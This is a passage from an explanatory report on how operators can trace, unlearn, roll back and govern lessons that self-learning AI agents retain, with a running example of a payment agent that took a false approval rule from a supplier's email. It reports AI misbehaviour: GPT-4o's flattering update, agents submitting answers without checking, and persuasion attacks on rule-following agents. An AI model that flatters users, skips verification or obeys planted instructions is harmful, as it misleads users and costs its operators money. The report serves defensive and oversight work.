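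They then looked for such information in models that had gone through unlearning. At each layer they trained a new decoder on part of the supposedly forgotten material and tested it on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model that had gone through unlearning with NPO answered 2004, but a new decoder attached three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

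That requires access to the weights, which an ordinary user of the payment agent would not have. Two other results are closer to normal use. The first comes from repeated sampling, a test that Reisizadeh and several of the same colleagues had proposed in 2025. When they drew 64 answers instead of one, a leakage score that was 96.4 for the original model was still between 80.6 and 93.2 after unlearning. An agent that handles hundreds of invoices also draws many samples, so one clean answer about approvals is weak evidence that unlearning worked.

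The second result concerns further training. The researchers trained the models for 75 more steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles, then measured how closely each model could reproduce the articles' text:

| Model | After unlearning | After 75 more training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 56.3 | Not tested |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM, designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
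| PARS, the researchers' own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS trains the model against new decoders like those in the first test, so that these decoders recover less. It did best, but almost half of the original score returned. The table doesn't include a model retrained without the articles, so some of the rise may be new learning rather than recovered memory. Every method also damaged knowledge the models should have kept, lowering the score for it from 55.2 to between 40 and 43.

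*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data that doesn't overlap with the forgotten content tends to bring that content back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation based on networks in which researchers could examine individual learned clauses. Training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost directly back along the path the erasure had taken. The erasure had apparently shifted the weights a short way without destroying what they encoded.

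This is a serious weakness for an adapter that trains every night. The approval rule could be absent in a test on Monday and return by Friday, even if nobody had shown the agent another false approval. Repeated unlearning requests add to the risk. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes cases in which each new round of unlearning reduced performance on retained data, and later rounds made forgotten examples recognisable again. The company should use approximate unlearning only as a temporary measure, repeat its approval test after every update, and replace A1 with a retrained adapter when it can.

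### Finding the transcripts that taught the rule

Retraining and unlearning both need a list of examples to remove. If the provenance record for A1 is incomplete, the company might turn to training-data attribution, which, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The classic formula is the influence function:

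influence = g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

The vector g_example is the gradient from one training example, and g_output is the gradient for the behaviour under investigation. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A large influence score means that training on the example moved the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour.

Exact calculation is intractable for large language models, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), so researchers compress the gradients and approximate H. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. In a smaller test with 233,000 examples, answering 1,000 queries took 7 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method that spent almost all its time loading stored gradients. But the operator has to calculate and store a compressed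 gradient for every training example before running any queries.

Accuracy is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed, at least for agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution could find the rollouts already known to have caused a behaviour. In some rollouts during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a small model received extra reward for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT".

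The methods identified when the model was learning, but not which rollouts had taught it the behaviour. About 40% of the rollouts they selected were correct, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing when all of them earn the same reward. The planted bonus made rewards differ at some steps, which made the gradients at those steps larger. Among the steps where training had an effect, no method did noticeably better than random choice.

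Nautiyal then scored individual responses. A method that always ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. After a correction for fluency, the scores for three training runs were 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629. The second model's score fell to 0.526 on another set of its responses. These tests used newly generated responses because the training logs had kept hashes of the original rollouts, not their text.

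In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while retraining without the same number of random rollouts had no effect. This is the work of one researcher on a small model, and gradients for the trigger word alone did point in a consistent direction, so better attribution methods may follow. For now, attribution might help the company decide which nights to examine first. To show that A1 learned the rule from certain transcripts, the company would have to retrain without them.

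### Checking that a repair preserves other behaviour

A repaired A1 may ask for two approvals and yet have become worse at spotting duplicate invoices. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, propose a check for such side effects. The operator sets aside some past situations, called anchors, and keeps them out of training. When someone proposes new weights θ̂, the program tests mixtures of the old and new weights,

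θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ̂

and accepts the largest tested α for which the model's behaviour changes by no more than a budget ε at every anchor. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Suppose the old adapter flags a duplicate invoice 95% of the time. A fall to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.017, which a budget of 0.05 would allow. A fall to 80% gives 0.094, and the program would reject it.

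The check proves only that behaviour at the anchors stayed within the budget. To extend the guarantee to other situations, Ariq and Shahid need two assumptions: every protected situation lies within a distance ρ of some anchor, and the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance. The largest possible change is then

ε + Lρ

With ε = 0.05, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.25, five times the budget. L and ρ were not estimated in the experiment, so the wider guarantee remains theoretical. Small changes can also add up, and 90 nightly updates could each pass while the adapter drifted a long way, so the operator also needs to compare each version with a fixed reference.

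The experiment used smartphone movement data and a simple classifier for six activities. The check reduced forgetting of earlier groups of people from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but it also lowered final accuracy from 93.04% to 88.48%. A model that stopped learning after the first group also forgot nothing and reached 84.42% accuracy. Ariq and Shahid have not tested the method on a language model or an adapter. A small divergence also does not show that the agent still performs its task well.

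The check also preserves bad behaviour if an anchor contains it. An anchor with a $3,200 invoice would make the program reject the correction or accept only part of it. If it accepted part at α = 0.4, the result would still be 60% old weights. Ariq and Shahid warn that the check must not block necessary corrections. The company should leave approvals out of the anchors and test them separately against its written policy.

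### Keeping experience in context or in weights

These difficulties would matter less if agents could learn just as well from stored text. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from text in the context with learning through weight changes. The tests used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments, such as a code repository and a bank database. The agent either read complete records of its earlier attempts or used an adapter trained on the same kind of experience.

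| Where the agent kept its experience | Average success, best method | How to withdraw one bad lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.8% | Nothing to withdraw |
| Context | 49.4% | Delete the record and any later ones it influenced |
| Weights | 37.0% | Unload, retrain or unlearn |
| Both | 51.6% | All of the above |

Context gave a larger gain than weight updates and is much easier to correct. Adding weight updates to the best context method raised success by only 2.2 percentage points. But context has limited room, and on the code repository the agent could fit records of only about three to six of the 21 earlier tasks, depending on how it chose them.

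Fallah and colleagues found the opposite. Their agent had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The agent succeeded in 75.2% of cases with the best weight updates, 24.1% with past examples in context and 27.2% with neither. The two studies' results probably differ because of the tasks. Knowing how a database is organised helps with the next question about it, but a record of one manipulative conversation may not help an agent resist a new one. The training conditions also differed. Mirtaheri and colleagues let the agent try each task 16 times in parallel, which a company can't do with a real payment, whereas Fallah and colleagues used a single attempt.

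The weight updates also changed how agents used their stored experience. With context alone, agents on the bank database increasingly submitted answers without running a query. Adding GRPO restored much of that checking. A payment agent with a long record of smooth payments could also start skipping checks, so weight training may be worth more than 2.2 points where errors are expensive.

Changes are harder to withdraw when an agent has learned through both an adapter and stored records. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed one part at a time from such agents and retested them on tasks they had already seen. On the code repository, one agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both parts, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored records alone. Much of what the agent had learned therefore remained in its weights after the records were removed. In another environment, a set of everyday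 apps, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, so an adapter trained alongside stored records may work badly without them.

For the accounts-payable agent, the approval limit should stay in the written policy. The habit of checking that policy before paying is better suited to training because it will probably outlast any particular limit. The company could vary the limit at random across the training examples, so that the agent earns a reward only by looking it up and A1 has no fixed figure to learn.

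## Releasing, reverting and repairing a whole agent

Repairing S1, K1 and A1 one at a time is slow, and the agent may keep paying invoices in the meantime. The company could instead roll the whole agent back to a version from before the supplier's email. That is quick only if the company saved complete versions and knows which one was sound.

### Parts that have to go back together

Suppose the company restores last month's system prompt and changes nothing else. The old prompt may refer to a skill that no longer exists, or describe a payment form that the bank has since replaced. Most parts of an agent depend on others in this way:

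| Part restored alone | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The skills and tools it mentions | The agent looks for a skill that is gone |
| Memory | The search index built from it | The index still returns text from a deleted S1 |
| Tool schema (the description of a tool's inputs) | The outside service | The bank rejects requests in the old format |
| Skill | Tools and stored notes | An old K1 asks for an approval form the company has retired |
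| Adapter | One exact base model | A1 behaves unpredictably on a newer model |
| Base model | The provider | The provider has withdrawn it |

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own programming work, argues that rolling back a retained item must restore the search indexes, the links between components and any saved configurations made from that item, as well as the visible memory or code. If the agent is running during the rollback, tasks already under way have to stay on compatible versions until they finish.

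Removing the original fault may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited errors from them. Restoring a complete earlier version avoids this problem if it predates the first harmful skill.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as six parts: the model, prompts, memory, tools, control logic and mandatory limits. To restore it, an operator may also need the memory format, the versions of outside services, feature switches, routing settings and the steps for converting data back. For the payment agent, an entry might read "version 12: this base model, no adapter, prompt 6, the memory snapshot of 3 March and its index, payment tool 2.1, approval policy 4". The release baselines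 described earlier could hold most of these items, but not yet the memory snapshot.

The memory snapshot has to include the marks that show which items are valid, as well as the text. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), corrupting such control information lowered the share of correct answers on selected questions from one memory benchmark by 40.54 percentage points, and restoring it recovered 39.19 points. On another benchmark, the loss was 30.60 points and the recovery was 26.24. The restoration relied on knowing the correct state, which a company has only if it saved a copy.

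### Releasing a change in four stages

A good release process creates restorable versions as a by-product. Lonkar proposes one with four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator freezes the proposed change | Hashes of the new and current versions; the measures and margins chosen in advance |
| Audit passed | The candidate passes tests on fresh cases and all mandatory checks | The cases, the evaluator's version, the scoring rules, and whether any result reached the program that proposes changes |
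| Limited trial | The candidate works with few users, few tools or small amounts | Start and end times, number of cases, measurements, alerts, the reason for any rollback, and any corrective actions |
| Committed | The candidate becomes the current version | A tested way to restore the version it replaced |

The candidate must not change during the trial, since the operator would then be watching a version that nobody had audited. If the agent saves notes as it works, the company would have to turn off new notes during the trial or audit each resulting version.

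To pass the audit, a candidate must improve at least one chosen measure by a set margin, stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected ability, and meet every mandatory requirement. The two-approval policy belongs with the mandatory requirements. K1 would probably have passed a test of processing speed, but no gain in speed should make up for a missing approval.

The statistical part of the audit uses a cautious estimate of the improvement, L:

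L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

Here d̄ is the average improvement over n test cases, scored from 0 to 1 by the company's usual evaluator. That evaluator may overrate the new version, so a more trusted procedure also scores m separate cases, and w̄ is the average overstatement found in them. The square-root terms allow for chance, and e and c are the permitted error rates for the two samples.

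Suppose the company runs three tests on its first candidate and accepts a total error rate of 5%. The formula below then makes e and c about 0.005. If the measured improvement is 0.15, the overstatement is 0.03 and both samples contain 20,000 cases, then

L = 0.15 − 0.023 − (0.03 + 0.046) = 0.051

and the candidate just clears a required margin of 0.05. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the same averages give L = −0.018, so the result is inconclusive and the company keeps its current version.

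An agent that proposes enough changes will eventually get a bad one through by luck, so the permitted error shrinks with each audit. For audit number j, with R tests and a total error rate α,

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

These allowances never add up to more than α, however many audits there are. With α at 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that one or more changes in the whole series pass the statistical tests without meeting the requirements being tested. The company is not allowed to restart the count after a rejection or a rollback.

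This requires a very large number of test cases. Lonkar calculates that the first audit needs 84,564 cases for each of three tests to be reasonably sure of passing a change that beats its threshold by 0.1, and the hundredth audit needs 231,929. A company that handles a few thousand invoices a year could not supply them, and no company could supply that many for every note. A small operator would have to rely mainly on mandatory checks, which one failed invoice is enough to trigger.

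Lonkar tested the method only in simulation. When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, the audit without the correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, and the full method accepted none. But when the correction was based on unrepresentative cases and estimated the overstatement at 0.05, the full method accepted at least one harmful change in all 3,000. The guarantee also covers only the audit, not the limited trial or live invoices that differ from the test cases.

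### Six edits that each passed

Checking changes one at a time can miss damage that builds up across them. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests an agent and rewrites its harness, rejecting any edit that makes a previously solved task fail.

In one run on telecoms customer-service tasks, the system added a reminder to the agent's rules in every round from 2 to 6. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% at round 4, then slipped to 94.7% by round 6 as newer reminders conflicted with older ones. A sixth reminder, in round 7, cut compliance to 80.7%. The system's reviewing model had classed all five earlier edits as the same kind, but it approved the sixth because its recent predictions had mostly been right.

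The acceptance rule did not detect the decline because it allowed the agent two attempts at each task and checked only whether the task still counted as solved. If one success is enough, a task that the agent completes 90% of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.1² = 99%. If the agent's success rate falls to 60%, the task still passes 84% of the time. Several such losses can accumulate before the rule detects any of them.

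The same weakness did more damage on a varied set of research questions. With one harness for all of them, accuracy peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% by round 15. When the system kept separate harness versions for different groups of tasks, accuracy reached 87.4% and did not fall back. The team measured these results on the same tasks it used to choose the edits, so they probably overstate how well the harnesses would do on new tasks. Separate harness versions, like separate adapters, would also let the company revert changes for one group of tasks without affecting the others.

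### Choosing the version to restore

Each accepted edit in *HarnessX* comes with a version to return to. If that is the previous version, undoing the sixth reminder restores a harness that already contained conflicting rules. The round 4 version scored higher, but the best score in a series is partly luck, so an operator should retest several older versions on fresh cases before choosing one. In this run, the system had replaced the accumulated reminders with a redesigned component by round 9, without reverting to an earlier version.

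A fixed reference, as in Lonkar's audit, catches slow decline only if the reference score is high enough. The round 6 harness scores 5.2 points above the starting score of 89.5% but 5.3 points below round 4, so a comparison with the starting score would miss the decline. The operator therefore has to raise the reference after a real improvement. Lonkar allows this after a separate test with its own tolerance, but the possible losses add up. Three replacements with tolerances of 2 points each, followed by a current tolerance of 3, allow a total decline of up to 9 points from the original.

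For the payment agent, the most recent version that nobody complained about may already contain the false rule. Suppose the company has these versions:

| Version | What it added | Contains the false rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Better reading of scanned invoices | No |
| 13 | N1, N2 and N3 | Yes |
| 14 | S1 | Yes |
| 15 | K1, and a check for duplicate invoices | Yes |
| 16 | A1 | Yes |

Unloading A1 and returning to version 15 would leave K1 controlling payments. The company can stop the error by restoring version 12, which is clean but lacks two accurate notes and the duplicate check. It can then add the good changes back and test them together, leaving out whatever came from N1. This is quick if the company recorded each change separately, but if version 15 exists only as one large file, someone has to work out what was in it.

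Version 12 also has no record of the mistake, so the agent could write N1 again from the supplier's email. *AgentRewind* (2026) deals with a similar problem within a single long task. It restores the agent's context and working environment together, but carries information from the abandoned attempts back to the earlier point. The company could likewise add the accountant's correction to version 12 before the agent starts work.

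Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back things the company was right to remove. If the company erased a former employee's details or cancelled the agent's access to a bank account after version 12, restoring the snapshot may undo those changes. The company needs to keep a list of deletions and cancelled permissions outside the agent and reapply them before the restored version goes live.

### What operators and products can restore

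Amazon Web Services advises operators to make sure they can restore an agent within five minutes and to rehearse this every quarter. A useful rehearsal tests the agent's behaviour as well as the speed of the restore. After restoring version 12, the company should rerun the $3,200 test invoice and search the memory for text from S1.

Products differ in what their version histories include. According to Zhou and colleagues, Prime Agent keeps prompts, skills, memory and the descriptions of its helper agents as editable state with a revision history and rollback, which covers what the agent has learned as well as its settings. DeepSeek Harness saves combinations of software components as presets, but the survey found no documented updates to learned memory or skills that a preset could restore. None of the fourteen products surveyed publicly documents weight updates learned from a customer's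 own code, so reverting the model itself is generally up to the provider.

OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT excessively flattering and more likely to encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The update finished rolling out on 25 April. OpenAI's account, published in early May, said that standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It suspected that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

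The company could act in the same order, first blocking payments with a single approval and then restoring the agent, including its memory.

### Payments that a rollback does not reverse

After the company restores version 12, the fourteen payments are still in other firms' bank accounts. It can respond only with compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones:

| What the company finds | Compensating action | What it cannot undo |
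|---|---|---|
| The invoice was correct | A second employee reviews it and records a late approval | The payment still broke policy on the day |
| The amount was too high | Request a refund or deduct the difference from the next invoice | The supplier may refuse |
| The money went to the wrong firm | Ask the bank to recall it, and pay the right supplier | The money may be gone, and the supplier has waited |

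Most of the work is finding out which row each payment belongs in. The agent's logs aren't enough to do this, so the company also has to compare the payments with contracts and delivery records.

Recovery can also create new payments. If the bank makes a transfer but the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may try again and pay the supplier twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated this fault in twelve business tasks and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the fault. Two small open-weight models completed 83.54% of the runs without faults. They recovered from the fault in 46.72% of the cases they could complete without it. Simply retrying repeated an outside effect in 53.33% of trials. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did worse, recovering from 21.48% of faults when they simply retried.

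The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Adding keys raised recovery for the two commercial models to only 33.20%, because just three of the twelve services checked them. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services check keys, without changing the agents, recovery rose to 97.24% and there were no duplicates.

Keys did not help when a fault stopped a job halfway through. On four multi-step tasks, the commercial models never recovered from these faults by retrying, with or without the standard keys. Checking the outside system's state first raised recovery to 25.89%, but all of those successes came from one task. In the other three, the agent could not see the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it.

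A rollback makes duplicates more likely. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, cites research showing that a restored agent may send a slightly different request than before, so the outside service treats it as new. The keys in *UndoBench* depend on the exact contents of the request, so a changed description would produce a new key. The company should make the key from the supplier and invoice number instead. It should also keep the list of completed payments outside the agent, so that restoring version 12 does not make paid invoices look unpaid.

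### Holding actions until the whole task passes

The best time to stop a bad payment is before it leaves the company. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, borrowing the idea from databases. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy, and messages, payments and other outside actions wait in a queue called an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the combined result against the user's request, the agent's permissions and company policy. Its rule is

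commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The task T may take effect only if it is valid under the current constraints C, its external effects E are still queued, and the system can undo its writes W and deletions D. If the check fails, Cordon discards the temporary copy and cancels the queue. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only record the action and support compensation. After a crash, it resends a released action only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete.

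Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks whose risk was often spread over several steps, such as reading a secret, summarising it and sending the summary. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In five tests of failed work, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks that the agent could resume. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar failures.

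In the payment case, Cordon would hold the $3,200 payment until its check, when the company could require two approvals. But each transaction covers only one task, and the agent wrote N1, S1 and K1 during earlier tasks. If the harness supplied K1 as an ordinary trusted skill, the record of that day's task would not lead back to the supplier's email. Cordon would need the sources from the company's inventory to make that link. Holding actions also causes delays, and Cordon cannot hold a payment until the end of a task if the agent's next step depends on the bank's reply.

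### How little anyone has measured

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations on stored state they cover. Retrieval appears in 269, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in only 27. The rollback count combines three tasks of increasing difficulty: restoring stored information, reversing a partly finished job and undoing an external effect. No works before 2025 covered rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Cordon's rollback tests come close to measuring this, but they restored files within one task rather than something an agent had learned over weeks.

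The survey proposes a test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It sends a memory system a sequence of events, such as a restart, a conflicting instruction, a deletion request or a cancelled permission. It then queries the system with neutral questions, reconstructs its state from the answers and applies fixed checks. The protocol scores what the system must do, such as recording a deletion or logging a rollback, separately from what it must avoid, such as revealing a deleted value. A single score would overrate a system that stores nothing, because such a system has nothing to leak.

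| System | Duties carried out | Prohibitions respected |
|---|---|---|
| A program that applies the protocol's rules directly | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Full text of all events, with or without search | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
| Mem0, run locally | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The text stores failed mainly where they had no field for the information, such as the permission currently in force. The pilot used nine event patterns and a small language model, and models of up to 8 billion parameters did no better when given the full text. Ding and colleagues have not tested whether adding the missing fields to a fact-extracting system would solve the problem. The protocol checks whether a system logs a rollback but does not yet measure how well the agent works afterwards or what resources the recovery takes.

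Later work fills some of the gap. Wang and colleagues report how often the dependency-guided repair described earlier, and the methods they compared it with, correct failures caused by faulty memories, and how much work each replays. A method that follows the agent's log replayed less work, only 9.1% as much as a full rerun, but it corrected 60.7% of failures against 85.3%, because it left more of the contaminated memory in place. *UndoBench* measures recovery from interrupted actions but does not test whether learned changes can be reversed. None of these studies restores a complete agent, with its memory, tools and adapter, after weeks of accumulated error.

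Some benchmarks save an agent's state in the middle of a task, try several recovery actions from that point, and check whether repeated tests pick the same best action. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can do so even when every action almost always fails. Suppose two recovery actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time. In a single trial of each, the chance that only the better one succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, the chance that only the other succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, and the chance that both succeed or both fail is the remaining 74%. If the actions succeed only 20% and 10% of the time, the probabilities are again 18%, 8% and 74%. A company rehearsing its rollback should therefore count how often the restored agent handles the test invoices correctly.

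## What law and auditors can require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require the company to keep any record of N1. Its record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring, education and assessing a person's credit, but not paying suppliers.

The law would cover a similar mistake in another job. Suppose a software firm sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it. The Act calls the firm the provider and the employer the deployer. A manager's email mentions that a delivery driver needs a driving licence. The agent saves this as a note and later writes a skill that marks down every applicant without a licence, including one who applied for a desk job.

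### Duties and dates

For systems on the Annex III list, the main duties are these:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | A description of the system and how its parts work together, kept for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 |
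| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | At least six months, for logs under their control | 2 December 2027 |
| Investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | An investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | An explanation to a person whom the decision has harmed | 2 August 2026 |

The dates differ because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three duties by sixteen months, as technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems in products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The other two duties kept their original date, so, as Mahale points out, people can already demand an explanation, although nobody yet has to keep the logs that would support one.

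Even that right may be weaker than it looks, because the amendment also postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, and both duties now in force refer to high-risk systems. Mahale treats the duties as fully applicable, but a provider could argue that they apply to no systems until December 2027. A court may have to decide.

Under Article 86, the employer has to explain the agent's role and "the main elements of the decision". It might have to tell the rejected applicant that the missing licence counted against them, but it would not have to explain that the rule came from an email about a different job. The duty falls on the employer, not on the firm that built the agent, so the employer may not know where the rule came from.

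The provider must investigate after a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Deleting the licence note at once could destroy evidence. The provider should save a complete copy of the agent, stop using it for hiring, and inform the authorities before editing or retraining anything.

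### What the logs have to contain

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to log events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", roughly a major change that nobody assessed in advance;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
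- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Mahale argues that these purposes concern the system as a whole, so a provider could log enough for all three and still be unable to show which retrieval or tool call decided a case. This is largely right, but Mahale's account of the first purpose leaves out substantial modification. That provision is the best argument in the Act for recording retained changes, because an agent that writes its own selection rules may modify itself substantially, and a provider would struggle to notice this without logging new skills.

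The argument is limited because the Act does not list what such a log entry must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of the recruitment agent can choose how much detail to log, and its choice may be no better than L0, the lowest of Mahale's four levels.

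A technical standard could fill this gap. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised), the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. But in its request for a logging standard, the Commission only asks the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. The law leaves the details to the standard, and the request doesn't specify them either.

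The draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Drafts at that stage are not public, so Mahale could not check whether it requires more than the Act. As of September 2026, Mahale had found no harmonised standard formally recognised by the EU under the Act, so providers could not yet rely on one.

### Six months of logs, ten years of documents

Suppose the recruitment agent saves the licence note in January, writes the skill in March and rejects the applicant in September. If the provider deletes logs after six months, an investigator in October can see that the agent rejected the applicant but not that it saved the note. The technical documentation will still exist, but it describes the agent in general, not what it learned in January.

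Providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024). Mahale describes the logs as expiring twenty times sooner than the documents, which treats this minimum as a fixed limit. If a system's lessons affect decisions for years, six months is hard to defend as a suitable period. But the provider makes that judgement first, and by the time an authority disagrees, the logs may be gone.

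From December 2027, national authorities will be able to demand the logs a provider has kept. The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain any data and documents needed to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms. Such an order could stop a provider from clearing an agent's memory during an inquiry, but it can't restore a note the agent has already overwritten.

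### Changes the provider planned in advance

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that a later substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

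Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The licence skill would probably not qualify for this exemption. A provider might have planned for the agent to learn about individual vacancies, but not for it to apply one vacancy's requirement to every job.

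Repairs can also count as modifications. CERRE lists unlearning among the changes that may affect compliance, along with fine-tuning, new tools and revised system prompts. A provider that wants to remove bad lessons quickly should therefore describe its repair methods and tests in the original documentation. Otherwise, the repair could require a new assessment.

CERRE leaves several common cases unresolved. In one, an employer retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change its accuracy for different groups. In another, a vendor replaces the underlying model. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to decide such cases.

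Assessing one system at a time can also miss a change's effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, a provider retrains a program that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its plan allows. A separate alarm system uses those scores to set its thresholds, and it may then work less well even though nobody changed it. Correcting a memory that several agents share could have the same effect.

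It is also unclear who is responsible when the agent makes the change. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. But the employer in the example only sent an email, and the agent wrote the skill. CERRE raises a similar problem with general-purpose agents that drift into high-risk work on their own, and concludes that rules that assume a company made a deliberate choice do not fit these agents well.

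Under the 2026 amendment, a type of system already on the market before the new duties apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether a skill that an agent writes for itself counts as a design change. If it does not, an agent released in November 2027 could learn for years without coming under the logging duty.

### The American version for medical devices

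The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed form of advance approval, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it express authority to approve such plans in 2022. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks a manufacturer for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

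For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a program that reads X-rays if the new version detects at least as many fractures on a fixed set of images. Plans can cover automatic updates and changes that differ between hospitals, so in principle they could suit agents whose copies learn different things. A plan cannot cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use.

The US and EU systems differ mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it. In the EU, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, carry out the assessment without an outside body, so they have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible.

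FDA plans apply only to medical devices, but the same approach can be tried on the recruitment agent:

| Change | Could an advance plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| A note about one vacancy | Probably, if the plan limits its use to that vacancy |
| A nightly adapter update | Probably, if the plan fixes the training method, the tests and the way back to the previous version |
| A replacement base model | Only if the plan sets out how to test the whole agent again |
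| A skill that marks down applicants without a licence | Probably not, because it creates a new selection rule |
| A tool that analyses video interviews | Probably not, because it adds a new function and a new kind of data |
| Removal of a bad lesson from the weights | Probably, if the plan includes the method and a test for side effects |

A plan works best where one test covers many changes, as with an X-ray program that has one main task and a stable set of test images. But a skill that an agent writes for itself may need a test that nobody thought of when the provider wrote the plan. It is safer to let the agent make only the kinds of change that the provider can test, and to hold anything else for a person to review.

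### Erasing personal data while keeping evidence

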